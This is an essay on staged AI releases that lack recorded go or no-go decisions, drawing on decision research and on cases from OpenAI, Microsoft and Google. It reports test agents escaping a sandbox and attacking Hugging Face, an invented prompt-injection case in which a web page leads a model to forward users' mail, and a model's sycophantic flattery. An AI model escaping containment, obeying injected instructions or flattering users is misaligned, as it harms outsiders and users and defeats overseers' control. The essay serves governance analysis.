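# Staged deployment without a recorded go or no-go decision

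## What a go or no-go decision is, and how a staged release can go without one

Staged deployment means putting a system into use in steps, each giving it more users, more access or more autonomy. AI companies rarely release a new model to everybody at once. They train it, let their own staff use it, give it to a few outsiders and then to more, and later connect it to tools that widen what it can do. This lets a developer learn from a small step before taking a larger one, but it works only if somebody asks, between steps, whether the next one should happen. An organisation can get from the first step to the last without anybody asking.

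A go or no-go decision is an explicit choice about whether a defined next step may happen, made by someone entitled to make it. The phrase is familiar from spaceflight, where a director polls the controllers before a launch and each answers "go" or "no go". Such a decision has five parts.

A go or no-go decision needs a precisely stated question. "Shall we carry on with the preview?" is too loose, because two people can say yes to it and mean different things. "May 5,000 paying customers use the model, without web access, until 1 March?" is precise enough. There must also be a real option to refuse. If the contracts are already signed and nobody in the room could say no without breaking them, the meeting is a briefing rather than a decision. The person or group deciding must have the authority to do so, which expertise or seniority alone does not give them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*,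 OpenAI's published rules on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees, so a favourable recommendation from the group is not yet a go. The decision must also be made before the step becomes hard to reverse, and be kept in a dated record that later readers can consult.

Two people can make a decision without recording it, but a go or no-go decision needs a record because the release also binds people who did not take part in the decision, including some who join the company a year later. Without a record, they cannot tell how much was permitted.

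Most large organisations do not work this way most of the time. The sociologist Carol Weiss's 1980 article *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* drew on interviews with 155 people in senior posts, such as bureau chiefs and hospital directors, at federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States. She and her colleagues wanted to know how these officials used social research in reaching decisions, but many of them balked at the word "decisions". In trial interviews, asking people what kinds of decisions they made caused so much discomfort that the researchers asked about the main functions of the job instead. Federal officials said that Congress made the real decisions, state officials called themselves a conduit for money and rules, and local officials felt constrained by everybody else's requirements. People at the very top often felt that they were rubber-stamping what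 the offices below had already settled.

Weiss called the result decision accretion, meaning that a policy builds up from many small acts without one recognisable decision. She wrote that the process often lacks acknowledged responsibility, boundaries in time, purpose, calculation and a sense that the matter is significant. The missing sense of significance does much to explain the other gaps, because people do not convene meetings about matters that look trivial. Her evidence is limited because the interviews record how officials saw their work, and an official may disclaim power out of modesty or caution. Weiss also did not trace particular policies back through the files to check whether somebody had made a decision.

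Lindquist (1988), in *What do decision models tell us about information use?*, complained that her idea "does not give us much to work with", since it treats large and small policy actions alike. He preferred to distinguish routine decisions, which a few people handle under an agreed policy, from incremental ones, where a somewhat wider group argues over marginal changes, and from fundamental ones, which involve everyone with a stake. He derived these categories from theory and called them tentative. If each step of a staged release counts as routine, only a few people handle it, even if the steps add up to a large change.

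In *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, Mintzberg and Waters (1990) described "decision" as a construct and doubted that an action needs an identifiable decision behind it. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) developed this doubt in *Opening up Decision Making*, using the example of a leg that kicks when a doctor strikes the knee, without any commitment to kick. They argued that researchers see a firm act, assume it must first have decided to, and look for the moment of decision, which they usually find. Only machine-like bureaucracies make it a principle that explicit commitment must come before every action.

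If they are right, we should not expect every company that has released a model to have a go or no-go decision on file, because someone has to set one up deliberately. The fact that organisations often act without deciding is still no reason to go without such a decision, for example when launching a rocket.

### The stages of a release, and what each makes harder to undo

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment includes several steps with quite different consequences, so a finer division is useful.

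Training comes first. The developer spends money and computing time it cannot recover, but the more lasting result is a model file that somebody could steal or copy. Danger to outsiders can also begin during training. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

An incident in July 2026 shows why. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and blames OpenAI's "decision to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. In CBS News' *California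 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Somebody at OpenAI may have decided to run the tests on those terms, but the complaint may also be inferring a decision from the fact that the tests took place, which is the inference Langley and colleagues distrusted. In either case, the harm reached an outside company during testing, so a check placed only at the point of release would have come too late.

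Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff or systems use a model before, or without, its public release. The developer can switch the model off in minutes, but removing its work takes longer. If engineers have used it to write software, its code will already be in the company's products, and possibly in the tools that will test the next model.

The developer next gives access to selected testers, perhaps a few dozen specialists under a confidentiality agreement. It can cancel their accounts, but it cannot take back what they have learned about the model or the outputs they have kept. A limited preview, open to customers by invitation or from a waiting list, usually comes with an announcement. If the developer withdraws the model after that, it does so publicly, and after sales staff have quoted prices and customers have made plans.

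At general release, anyone who signs up can use the model. Other firms build products on it, so withdrawing it breaks products its developer has never heard of. Malicious users also get time to find out how to misuse it. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them, because other people have copies.

The last stage is easy to overlook because the developer releases nothing new and instead gives a model already in use a web browser, or permission to run programs or spend a customer's money. A person normally has to act on a chat answer before it has any effect, but when the model sends a payment itself, that step is gone. The underlying model may also change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. People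 naturally schedule reviews around major training runs, so an improvement made without one gives them no such occasion.

As long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, the off switch works about as well at the end of this sequence as at the beginning, but using it would hurt or embarrass more people. Stopping therefore becomes more damaging and more difficult, which is called momentum. Escalation of commitment can add to momentum. It is the habit of putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it.

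### Four ways the decision goes missing

In the simplest case, nobody ever asks whether to go ahead. Langley and colleagues repeat, only as a story, an account of a large European car maker whose top management hired consultants to find out who had "decided" to introduce a major new model. Perhaps no one had, and the car came out of thousands of small acts that began when somebody made a clay model of a speculative design and somebody else saw what it would mean for the engineering. People may also fail to ask the question because they are deciding something else. Weiss gives the example of a state agency that is short of office space and moves to a suburb with poor public transport. It has in effect chosen to employ fewer people from the inner city, while its own equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff. A developer might similarly move customers to new servers on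 which an experimental model happens to be the default.

In other cases people do answer the question, but only aloud. Langley and colleagues quote an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." He could not remember a committee meeting that came to a vote; usually someone would sum up a developing position, and the others would nod or state their terms. The group may well have made a real choice. But a month later, one person who nodded may remember simply agreeing to a preview, while another remembers agreeing on condition that the security team finished its tests first. Conditions are easily lost this way because it is quicker to tell others only that the group said yes.

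A record written afterwards is harder to spot, because the file looks complete. Langley and colleagues imagine a company that announces a new factory. A researcher finds the board minute approving it, but the owner had visited the site and made up her mind six months earlier, so the minute misdates the commitment. In a model release, the equivalent would be an approval form that an executive signs on launch morning, after the press release has gone out. The paperwork includes the question, the decider and the record, but the executive no longer has the option to refuse.

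Finally, people can stretch an approval for one scope to cover a wider one. Weiss describes a federal agency that gets a call from a local programme with more applicants than places. A staff member gives some off-the-cuff advice. Over the next few weeks, programmes in three more cities call with similar questions and get the same advice, which soon becomes policy. Her graver example is the American bombing of Cambodia, which the government kept secret by double bookkeeping. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser at the time, wrote in 1979 that officials had set up the false reporting for a single strike in March 1969, which they expected to be the only one. About two and a half months later, it became a continuing practice, repeated by rote and "without a special new decision". Kissinger had an obvious interest in making the secrecy look thoughtless rather than intended,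 so his account is weak evidence about motive, but it describes very well how a one-off permission becomes a standing one.

### Five approvals and no decision

Suppose a company has properly approved a trial of a new model. The written approval allows 500 testers to use the model for four weeks, only in chat, and is based on safety tests of the model in chat.

In week two, an account manager lets the testing firms invite colleagues, since the firms and their agreements are unchanged, and the number of users rises to 1,500. In week four, the programme manager removes the end date because useful feedback is still arriving. In week five, an engineer turns on web browsing, which the company's older model has had for a year without trouble. In week seven, the head of infrastructure finds spare capacity and drops the invitation requirement, and soon there are 40,000 users. In week nine, a partnerships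 manager lets the model read and send email from users' accounts because a large client has asked for it and the feature worked well in a demonstration.

All five acted within their jobs, could have refused, and left a record, but in five different ticketing systems. The company now has a model with eighty times the approved number of users, no end date, and access to the web and private mail, and its safety tests cover none of that. The largest new danger requires both web and mail access, which were approved separately. Hidden instructions on a hostile web page can lead the model to forward a user's private mail to a stranger. The engineer who approved browsing was looking at a model that could only answer questions, and the partnerships manager was checking whether the emails went out correctly.

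The main problem was that each approver compared the proposed change with the previous week's deployment instead of with the original approval. Nobody was asked to decide whether a model tested only in chat should be allowed to read the web and handle the mail of 40,000 people, and it is not clear that any of the five approvers would have had the authority to decide that.

### A missing decision and a bad one

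Someone with the authority to answer might have said yes if asked, and been right. The nine weeks might also end without harm, as many small extensions do. An unrecorded go that turns out well is probably common in any company that moves quickly.

A release can also do harm after a real go or no-go decision. A committee can ask a precise question, have real power to refuse, study the evidence, write everything down, and still approve a model that does damage because the tests missed something. That decision was bad, or perhaps only unlucky, but it was made. The committee needs better tests or better judgement, while the invented company needs somebody whose job is to ask whether to go ahead. The committee can also go back to the evidence that misled it. The company has learned mainly that extensions do no harm, because its first five did none, and it will be more willing to make a sixth.

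Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety. The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI had a real option not to release in this case, which outsiders can seldom establish when a release goes ahead. It does not show that the decision was right, since a company can also hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

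## AI releases and tests that went ahead without a clear recorded decision

Outsiders seldom see how an AI company decides on a release. Most of what they know comes from former employees, reporters' unnamed sources and lawsuits. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, and his lawyers could question its former executives under oath. Other developers may have had similar cases that no lawsuit has revealed.

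### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft let some people in India use an early version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine. OpenAI had built the model and did not release it to the public until March 2023. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release, and it had not approved this test. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

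Somebody at Microsoft must have chosen to run the test, but the reports do not name that person, and they disagree about OpenAI's role. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI advising against it, unless the advice came from staff lower down. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. He was summarising reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. A more neutral summary of Hagey's work, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, supports only the claim that Altman failed to tell his board about the test. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

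Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The confirmation is the firmest evidence in the case, because Microsoft had nothing to gain from it. If Shaw made the denial in good faith, Microsoft could not easily find out which model its own search engine had been running. With a dated record, it could have checked.

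The case does not quite match any of the four ways a decision can go missing. People at Microsoft presumably did decide, but they could not give the joint board's approval, and apparently nobody waited for the board to answer. They may have seen the test as one more trial of a search feature on a small group of users, which search companies run all the time. That is a guess, but it would fit the lack of a sense of significance that Weiss found among her officials.

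Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the model being tested did not itself present a huge risk. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she objected to the precedent, because the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" before its technology became more powerful. Thezvi thinks the harm may have been larger. The chatbot's behaviour became part of the text on which developers train later models, so he considers a permanent effect on those models plausible, though he does not measure it. His argument is at least a reason not to treat a small trial as fully reversible.

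The best-documented consequence is a loss of trust. Business Today (2025), drawing on Hagey's book *The Optimist*, lists perceived deception, poor governance and safety concerns among the reasons the directors began to doubt Altman. They also had no advance word of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and Helen Toner, then a director, later said the board learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). That is a failure of oversight, but OpenAI's executives may still have made a proper decision to launch and not thought it needed a board meeting.

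### Whether GPT-4 Turbo could skip the board

A year later, the argument was over whether a model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board at all. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in longer texts. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

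Three former insiders have told this story, but they count for less than three independent witnesses because some of them got it from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included it in a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati. Questioned under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that part of the memo came from her. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew when he wrote the memo. SarkariForms reports that McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo, but she was one of the directors who received Sutskever's memo.

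Kwon's own account would be stronger evidence, since only he and Altman know what they said to each other. According to Thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Kwon, the head lawyer, denied ever giving the advice. Even so, he and Altman could have misunderstood each other. A lawyer might say that a contract does not strictly require a review, and a chief executive in a hurry might take that to mean no review is necessary.

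It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the 2026 trial that Altman released the model without one. When Molo put this to an expert witness named Schizer, he replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the safety board.

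Despite his criticism, Thezvi thinks leaving the board out "was not crazy" for this model. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model already in wide use, and a company could reasonably exempt such variants, but someone still has to grant the exemption. By Murati's account, Altman told her what the lawyers thought, and she had to ask a lawyer herself. Of the four forms, this is closest to the decision that people make only in conversation. Exemptions are especially likely to be made this way, because a person who says "this one doesn't need approval" does not feel that they are approving anything.

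The directors had already run into a similar problem in winter 2022, when Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the account is right, Altman either misled the directors or lost track of what the board had approved. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes Murati's broader complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". When everyone concerned can check a record of each decision, it is harder to give them conflicting accounts, by accident or on purpose.

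OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was one of dozens of complaints. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". OpenAI now has published rules on who approves a release.

### GPT-4o and a launch date set before the tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. A new testing protocol meant to stop the company's models from causing catastrophic harm should have come first. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

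Three people told the *Washington Post*, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to speed through the testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model before testing began. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders cannot judge how close they were to the final approval. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Post* that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

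The party invitation, the detail people remember, proves little by itself, because companies book venues early and can cancel them. It matters much more whether the leaders would have moved the date if a test had gone badly three days before the launch. If so, they had a real choice and made it in a hurry; otherwise, the release was already certain and the tests could only describe it. Outsiders can't tell which, because no test seems to have produced a result bad enough to make the leaders choose.

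OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. The card rated the model's overall risk as medium, which the company's rules allowed for deployment. Publishing the card late does not mean that OpenAI approved the launch late, though it looks that way. Managers may have signed a complete assessment before the launch. The testimony supports a weaker charge, that OpenAI set the launch date before it had the evidence and left its testers little time to change anyone's mind.

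OpenAI does not seem to have responded by giving testers more time. In April 2025, Storyboard18 relayed a *Financial Times* report in which eight people familiar with the matter said safety checks on new models lasted only a few days. They said the testing was less rigorous than before and had fewer resources. OpenAI was then about to release its o3 model. These sources are also anonymous, but there are more of them, and they describe a practice rather than a single week of testing.

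### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro raises a different problem, because the company said openly that it had not yet published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and gave a reason. Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 under an "experimental" label for paying subscribers and developers, and within days opened it to free users of its Gemini app. It did both without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would report publicly on the safety of its important models.

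Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published the model card because it regarded the release as experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before general availability. She added that Google had already run safety tests, including attempts by its own staff to make the model misbehave. In that explanation, she did not say who approved the wider release or who judged that the experimental label still fitted it.

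The known objections came from outside Google, and any objections inside the company in March were not made public. When Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, several experts complained that it lacked detail and left out the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge.

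A model card informs the public but does not authorise a release, so a missing card is weak evidence that no decision was made. Google could have held a thorough go or no-go meeting on 24 March and kept the minutes private. If anything was lost, it was probably the limit on the release's scope. "Experimental" is a reasonable label for a trial with a few thousand developers, but it describes how finished the product is, while the risk depends far more on how many people can use it and for what. Once anyone with a free account could use the model, the release was no longer limited in the way Doshi described, yet the label still served to excuse the delay. This looks like an approval for a small group being extended to a large one. The dates and Google's explanation fit that reading, but they cannot confirm it without the internal approval.

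### A decision that OpenAI did make

One month after Google's launch, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o. Its staff had asked beforehand whether to release it. The update reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a few days later.

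Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert testers try the model by hand, and compared the old and new versions on a small share of real users. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem because they were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test that measured sycophancy.

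By its own account, the company then had to choose between holding the update back because of the testers' subjective impressions and launching it because of the favourable numbers. It launched the update, and later said that was the wrong decision.

This case has most of what the earlier cases lack. The question was definite, refusal was possible, and the people deciding heard the objection but gave more weight to other evidence. Their reasoning was defensible, since a company that dropped every update that gave some tester a bad feeling would release very little, and the favourable data came from actual users. But the data measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

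This account comes entirely from a statement OpenAI wrote after a public embarrassment. The statement is more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but OpenAI still chose what to include and did not name the person who decided to launch. Outsiders also don't know whether anybody wrote the decision down before the launch.

The changes OpenAI announced suit a case where a decision was made badly rather than not made at all. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand and to let some users opt in to trying new versions early. It admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

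### Who accepted the test conditions before the Hugging Face attack

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A California law, SB 53, had made such commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). Altman had announced that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had therefore assessed the risk and disclosed the result, and the dispute was over what it then had to do. No court has tested the watchdog's claim.

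In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, which led to a much larger legal dispute. Here, somebody needed to approve the test itself.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. There can be a good reason to do this, because testers need a model that does not refuse if they want to find out the worst it can do. But without safeguards, the safety of everyone outside depends on the test environment and the people monitoring it. Deciding that the environment is good enough is therefore a go or no-go decision, and arguably a weightier one than many product launches.

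When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that required an internal committee to examine each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. It is unclear from this description whether the committee also reviewed the environments where staff test models.

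The public statements about the lawsuit do not show who judged the conditions acceptable. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint of 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta attributes the choice to "OpenAI" as a whole, without naming a person, a meeting or a date. The company's published replies do not include these details either. The test may therefore have had a formal approval that turned out badly, an informal agreement in a meeting, or a standing permission granted when models were weaker. An engineer may also have started it as a matter of routine.

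Bonta's wording leaves the same uncertainty. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Anyone who saw the signs and carried on made a decision of sorts, even if nobody recorded it, but if everybody missed them, nobody had a reason to ask whether the tests should continue. Elsewhere he goes further, alleging that OpenAI broke its internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He makes all these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes them to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

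OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered the suit in general terms, saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour by its models that departs from what the company wants. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps he cited, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. He also complained that the suit singles out OpenAI, a remark CBS News carried as well. That complaint may be fair as far as the technology goes, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies, which he neither admits nor denies in his quoted remarks.

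In earlier statements, OpenAI conceded more about the test conditions. Soon after the incident, it wrote that it needed stronger "cyber protections during evaluation time and monitoring during internal testing", as KQED reported. It later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised "more isolated" test environments, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. These statements amount to an admission that the environment was not good enough, but they do not show that anyone knew this in July. Bonta needs to prove something close to that to show that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

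He also points out that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. When staff noticed the incidents matters more to the decision than how many there were, because one discovered in old logs in September, for example, could not have given anyone a reason to stop and reconsider before July. The complaint dates one intrusion, into Australian government websites, to June 2026, but OpenAI and outside parties identified the similar attacks it describes only after the one on Hugging Face.

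Internal documents could settle much of this, but the two sides disagree about how willing OpenAI has been to hand them over. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

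In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will examine its work from inside the company. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes broad access to models, source code and monitoring systems, but mentions no power to stop a test. The evaluators may also talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, so they could ask who approved a test and why.

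## How small commitments add up to an action nobody chose

An organisation can reach an outcome nobody chose by taking steps that each looked sensible at the time. Weiss's term for the result is "decision accretion", and four processes help to explain it. Money and promises already committed make it harder to stop. People compare each step with the previous one rather than with the starting point. Preparations for a step lead everyone to expect it. Eventually, objectors have to prove that the step is unsafe, whereas at the start its supporters would have had to prove that it was safe. These processes usually occur together in a real release, but a company that guards against one may leave the others unaddressed.

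### Money and promises already committed

Suppose a project costs £10 million and pays £12 million if it succeeds. The organisation started it when success looked almost certain, but has since learned that the chance is only 50%. The expected payment is now £6 million, so the whole project has an expected loss of £4 million, and nobody would start it today.

But the organisation has already spent 8, a sunk cost that no later choice can recover, so the managers are right to ignore it. If they finish, they pay another 2 and can expect 6 in return, a gain of 4.

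Now suppose finishing also causes an expected harm of 5 to outsiders, whether or not the product makes money. The organisation still gains 4 because it does not bear the harm, but the total for everybody is a loss of 1. Finishing can therefore be rational for the organisation and still wrong overall.

With 8 already spent, the organisation gains by finishing if the chance of success is above 2/12, or about 17%. If it counted the harm to outsiders, it would need a chance above 7/12, or about 58%. Counting that harm, the project was not worth starting even if success was certain, since it would cost 10 and do 5 of harm to gain 12. (This leaves out any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, which would count in the project's favour.) Once the 8 has been spent, however, finishing may be best overall if success is likely enough. Early spending can therefore lead a fair-minded person to complete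 a project they would have refused to start, and a go or no-go decision made this late may honestly be "go".

Promises work differently, because breaking one costs something in the future. If the organisation has agreed to pay a partner 3 for cancelling, its advantage from finishing rises from 4 to 7. The overall sum hardly changes, since the partner receives what the organisation pays. The contract makes stopping more expensive for the organisation but doesn't make continuing any safer.

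Governments can commit lives and reputation in the same way. In a memo of 1 July 1965, George Ball, a senior official at the US State Department, warned President Johnson that heavy casualties in Vietnam would make it almost impossible to withdraw. He thought the United States was more likely to be humiliated than to succeed, "even after we have paid terrible costs". Most of what he described had not yet happened, but the government still sent the troops.

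### Do people throw good money after bad?

The managers in the example calculated correctly, but in escalation of commitment, people carry on even when the remaining costs outweigh what they can expect to get back. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment, in which 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. The company had $10 million of research money for one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others learned that somebody else had chosen it. They then saw invented results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

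Somebody who looks only at future earnings should not care who made the first choice. The students did not seem to care after good results, but after bad results, those who had picked the failing division themselves gave it more money than those who had inherited it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because the first choice no longer looks like a mistake if the division recovers.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of more than 160 studies to compare explanations for escalation. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. This is not always a mistake, because a project that has used up more money is usually closer to completion, as in the example above. Some experiments have failed to separate the effect of money spent from the effect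 of being close to completion.

Attempts to repeat Staw's own experiment have had little success. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition where escalation was expected, in which participants were responsible for a decision that had turned out badly, and did not observe it. Some participants cut the failing division's funding, and others split the money about equally.

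Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's materials in Polish to a sample 50% larger than his and analysed 365 people. Participants gave somewhat more to a division that was doing well (p = 0.018). Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (p = 0.828), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad news, which is central to Staw's theory (p = 0.704). However, the team did not ask responsible participants to write a brief justification of their first choice, as Staw had. If writing down reasons helps tie people to a choice, omitting this step could have removed the effect, and requiring decision-makers to record their reasons could make them less willing to change course.

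Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and when the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw from a preregistered experiment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, omits that experiment and lists one mixed result and one failure.

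In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) tested the related habit of sticking with something because of what one has already put into it. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse one. The general tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of this. So escalation probably does happen, but less consistently than its reputation suggests.

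Even where it is strong, it explains only some releases, because it applies only to someone who made a choice and then got bad news. That describes an executive who announced a launch and then heard about a failed safety test, but not the five employees who each widened the invented preview, since none of them had chosen the full expansion and the news was good every week.

The obvious remedy is for the executive to let someone else decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial lending and found that changing the decision-maker, or monitoring decision-makers more closely, reduced escalation. However, some lenders avoided the intervention by refusing to downgrade a borrower who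 had become riskier, and committed more to that borrower. A team building an AI model might similarly put off rating it as high-risk if that would bring in outside reviewers. Another proposed remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication from 2021.

AI systems may come to make some of these choices themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. After bad results, the model gave the originally chosen division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if it had not, so it committed slightly less money to its own failed choices. The researchers then told the model to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held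 stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. In that role it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The researchers did not test a version of this story without the pressures, so the model may have been escalating its commitment or simply playing the part it was given.

### The moving baseline

The employees in the invented company went wrong because their baseline moved every week. Suppose a committee likewise accepts any step that raises the risk by no more than 15% over the previous step. After two steps at that limit, the risk is 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32 times the original. After eight, it is 1.15⁸ ≈ 3.06 times the original, although nobody on the committee agreed to triple the risk. If the committee had instead capped the risk at 50% above the original level, it would have allowed two of these steps and rejected the third, which reaches 1.52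 times the original.

Triple the risk may still be acceptable if the original chance of an accident was one in a million, but somebody should have judged whether it was. In practice, people seldom have a reliable figure for the risk, and changes can interact, as web browsing and email access did in the invented case.

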